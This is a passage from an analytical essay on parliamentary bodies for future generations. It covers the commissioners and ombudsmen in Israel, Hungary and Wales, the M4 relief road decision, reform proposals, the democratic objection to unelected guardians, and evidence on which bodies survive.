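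The office contributed to policy. Shoham sat on the steering committee for a mandatory pensions law, passed after a crisis caused partly by poor forecasts. But the government rejected some of his recommendations, and senior members argued with him about the extent of his powers. The Knesset did not replace him when his term ended in 2006, and formally abolished the post in 2010. According to FDSD, members complained about its cost and interference in their work. One said that Shoham had failed to separate presenting facts from "determining morally what is good and what is bad". Lapid had also left politics in 2006, and few other politicians were prepared to defend the office.

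Hungary's ombudsman for future generations had wider support at first, because a campaign group had been calling for such an office since the 1990s. Parliament created the post in 2008 to protect the right to a healthy environment, and Sándor Fülöp became the first ombudsman. He could investigate, comment on proposed laws and sometimes hold up decisions. His work clearly divided members of parliament, some of whom worried about the economic cost of his interventions. The Fidesz party won a landslide in 2010, and a law passed the next year made his office part of the general human rights commissioner's. The same law also merged the ombudsman for minorities into the commissioner's office, so Fidesz was not singling out Fülöp. Parliament still elects an ombudsman for future generations, but the post is much weaker.

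### Wales and the M4 relief road

Wales has a commissioner who can demand answers from public bodies but cannot delay their decisions. The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their actions, and now covers 56 of them, according to Emerging Europe's *Who speaks for tomorrow?*. The commissioner has about 20 staff and can review how a public body makes its decisions. The body must then follow the commissioner's recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or finds another way to achieve the same aim. It must publish its response in either case.

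The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, became known for opposing the M4 relief road. The Welsh government wanted to build about 14 miles of motorway south of Newport, at a cost of at least £1.4 billion, to relieve congestion. In 2017 Howe told the public inquiry that the plan did not meet the aims of the 2015 act, and she later argued for spending the money on public transport. The inquiry's inspector disagreed and recommended building the road. On 4 June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road.

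Drakeford gave two reasons for refusing the road that did not involve the commissioner, although supporters of the act often count the refusal as a success for the commissioner. The government had other urgent uses for the money, and he gave more weight than the inspector did to the damage the road would do to the Gwent Levels, a protected wetland. He said he would have refused the road on environmental grounds even if it had been affordable.

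Party politics probably mattered more than Howe did. Drakeford's predecessor as Labour leader, Carwyn Jones, supported the road, and the party had promised a relief road before the 2016 election. Howe made her case while Jones was in office, but his government kept pursuing the plan. The decision went her way only after Labour changed its leader in December 2018, although the act and the commissioner had stayed the same. The comparison is imperfect because Jones left office before he had to make the final decision, and by then many Labour members opposed the road.

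Howe may still have made it easier for Drakeford to refuse the road. She gave its opponents an official ally and a legal argument, and the act made it normal to discuss how a road would affect people decades later. But nothing suggests that he would have approved it without her. Ministers made the decision themselves, so the case provides little evidence about whether a commissioner can change how a parliament votes.

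| Body | Could it delay decisions? | Could it demand answers? | What happened to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's committee | No | Yes, the government reports on its resolutions every year | Permanent since 2000 |
| Israel's commissioner | Yes, by asking for time to study a bill | Yes, public bodies had to hand over information | No commissioner after 2006 |
| Hungary's ombudsman | Yes, in some cases | Yes, through investigations | Much weaker since 2012 |
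| Wales's commissioner | No | Yes, public bodies must respond to recommendations | Outlasted its first holder's seven-year term |

### Proposals for reform, and the democratic objection

Jonathan Boston, a political scientist in New Zealand, mostly wants to improve what parliaments already do. In 2019 he and several colleagues suggested requiring every government bill to include an assessment of its long-term effects. That would be cheaper than a new office and would cover bills that a committee for the future never sees. But Koskimaa and Raunio warn that members might still concentrate on the short-term effects. A general duty can also easily become a formality, as the House foresight rule did.

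*Longtermist Institutional Reform*, by the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill, goes much further. It proposes research institutes inside government, assessments of how policies would affect posterity, and assemblies of randomly chosen citizens to consider long-term questions. Its boldest proposal is a separate legislative chamber devoted to future generations. If that chamber could block bills, it would have far more power than Shoham or Fülöp did. But existing legislators would normally have to vote to give up some of their own power to create it, and the Knesset did not keep even a commissioner who rarely used his powers.

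Many people object that such guardians are undemocratic. Voters cannot remove an unelected commissioner, and future people cannot say whether the commissioner represents them properly. A guardian could therefore block a policy that a majority wants while claiming to speak for future people. The Knesset member who accused Shoham of making moral judgements made a version of this objection.

Defenders can reply that voters already decide for people who have no say. A parliament that runs up debt or lets a species die out constrains later voters much more than a commissioner who asks for a month's delay. This is a good reason to give future people some representation, but it does not show that an official should be able to overrule an elected parliament.

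Changing the guardian's powers would answer more of the objection. *The Four-Branches Model of Government* (Tremmel, 2021) argues that offices for future generations should be able to propose laws rather than delay or prevent them, which would leave the final decision to elected members. However, a busy parliament can ignore a proposal, whereas it has to deal with a delay. FDSD's *Political institutions and policymaking* instead stresses public participation, which could show that a guardian is not just promoting personal opinions. Both changes make it harder for a guardian to act alone, although future people would still have no vote.

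Tremmel also considers the objection that nobody knows what future people will want. This is a serious problem for a commissioner choosing between a motorway and a wetland, because people in 2080 might prefer either. It matters much less for a catastrophe that could kill most people or destroy civilisation, which almost anyone would want to avoid. The case for a guardian is therefore strongest for extreme risks, but most of the disputes in Israel, Hungary and Wales were about more ordinary questions.

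### Do stronger powers shorten a body's life?

The abolition of Israel's office suggests that legislators get rid of guardians who become too powerful and ignore the rest. Koskimaa and Raunio make a similar argument in *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures*. They surveyed 192 national legislatures in 2020, but only 16 percent replied, so they also checked every parliament's website and interviewed ten officials and members. They found ten surviving bodies (eight committees and two research centres) and three that had failed. The survivors mostly write reports and stay away from bills, so they do not threaten other committees.

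The claim about strong bodies rests on two cases, Israel and Hungary, and both have other explanations. Israel's office lost its main sponsor just as its first term ended. In Hungary, a new government with a huge majority reorganised several watchdogs at once. Each office also depended heavily on one person, Shoham in Israel and Fülöp in Hungary, so it is hard to separate the effect of the office's powers from how he used them.

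Weak bodies do not reliably survive either. Argentina's Senate created a purely advisory Future Commission in 2019, and a change of government ended it after a few months. The Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future had no power and still lost its funding. Most of the surviving bodies are also too new to be good evidence that such bodies last. When the study came out in 2023, half of the ten had existed for five years or less, which is no longer than Israel's commissioner lasted.

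Weak bodies are often ignored, but there are exceptions. Chile's Senate committee for the future, which has only five members, helped bring about a science ministry in 2018. It also organises a large annual conference with the government and the country's academy of sciences, which gave ministers a reason to pay attention to it. Finland's committee has some influence through its members but very little through legislation. The House foresight rule is the best example of a weak arrangement being ignored, since it has lasted for half a century and committees have largely been able to disregard it.

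Support from several parties seems to predict a body's survival better than its lack of power does. Most members of Finland's parliament signed in support of its committee before it was created, while Argentina's commission was just as weak but lacked broad support. But such support does not make a body influential, and it may be easier to get for a body that cannot do much. None of these bodies removes the electoral incentives that Jacobs and others describe, so a government can listen to a committee for the future and still do what its voters want now.

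The best evidence that legislators dislike strong guardians is the bodies they refused to create. Germany's Bundestag twice rejected a full committee for the future because existing committees feared it would override them. In South Korea, two Speakers wanted such a committee, but members and the finance ministry opposed it, and the National Assembly got a research institute instead. If legislators usually block powerful bodies before they are created, there will be few to study, and it will be hard to learn whether they work.
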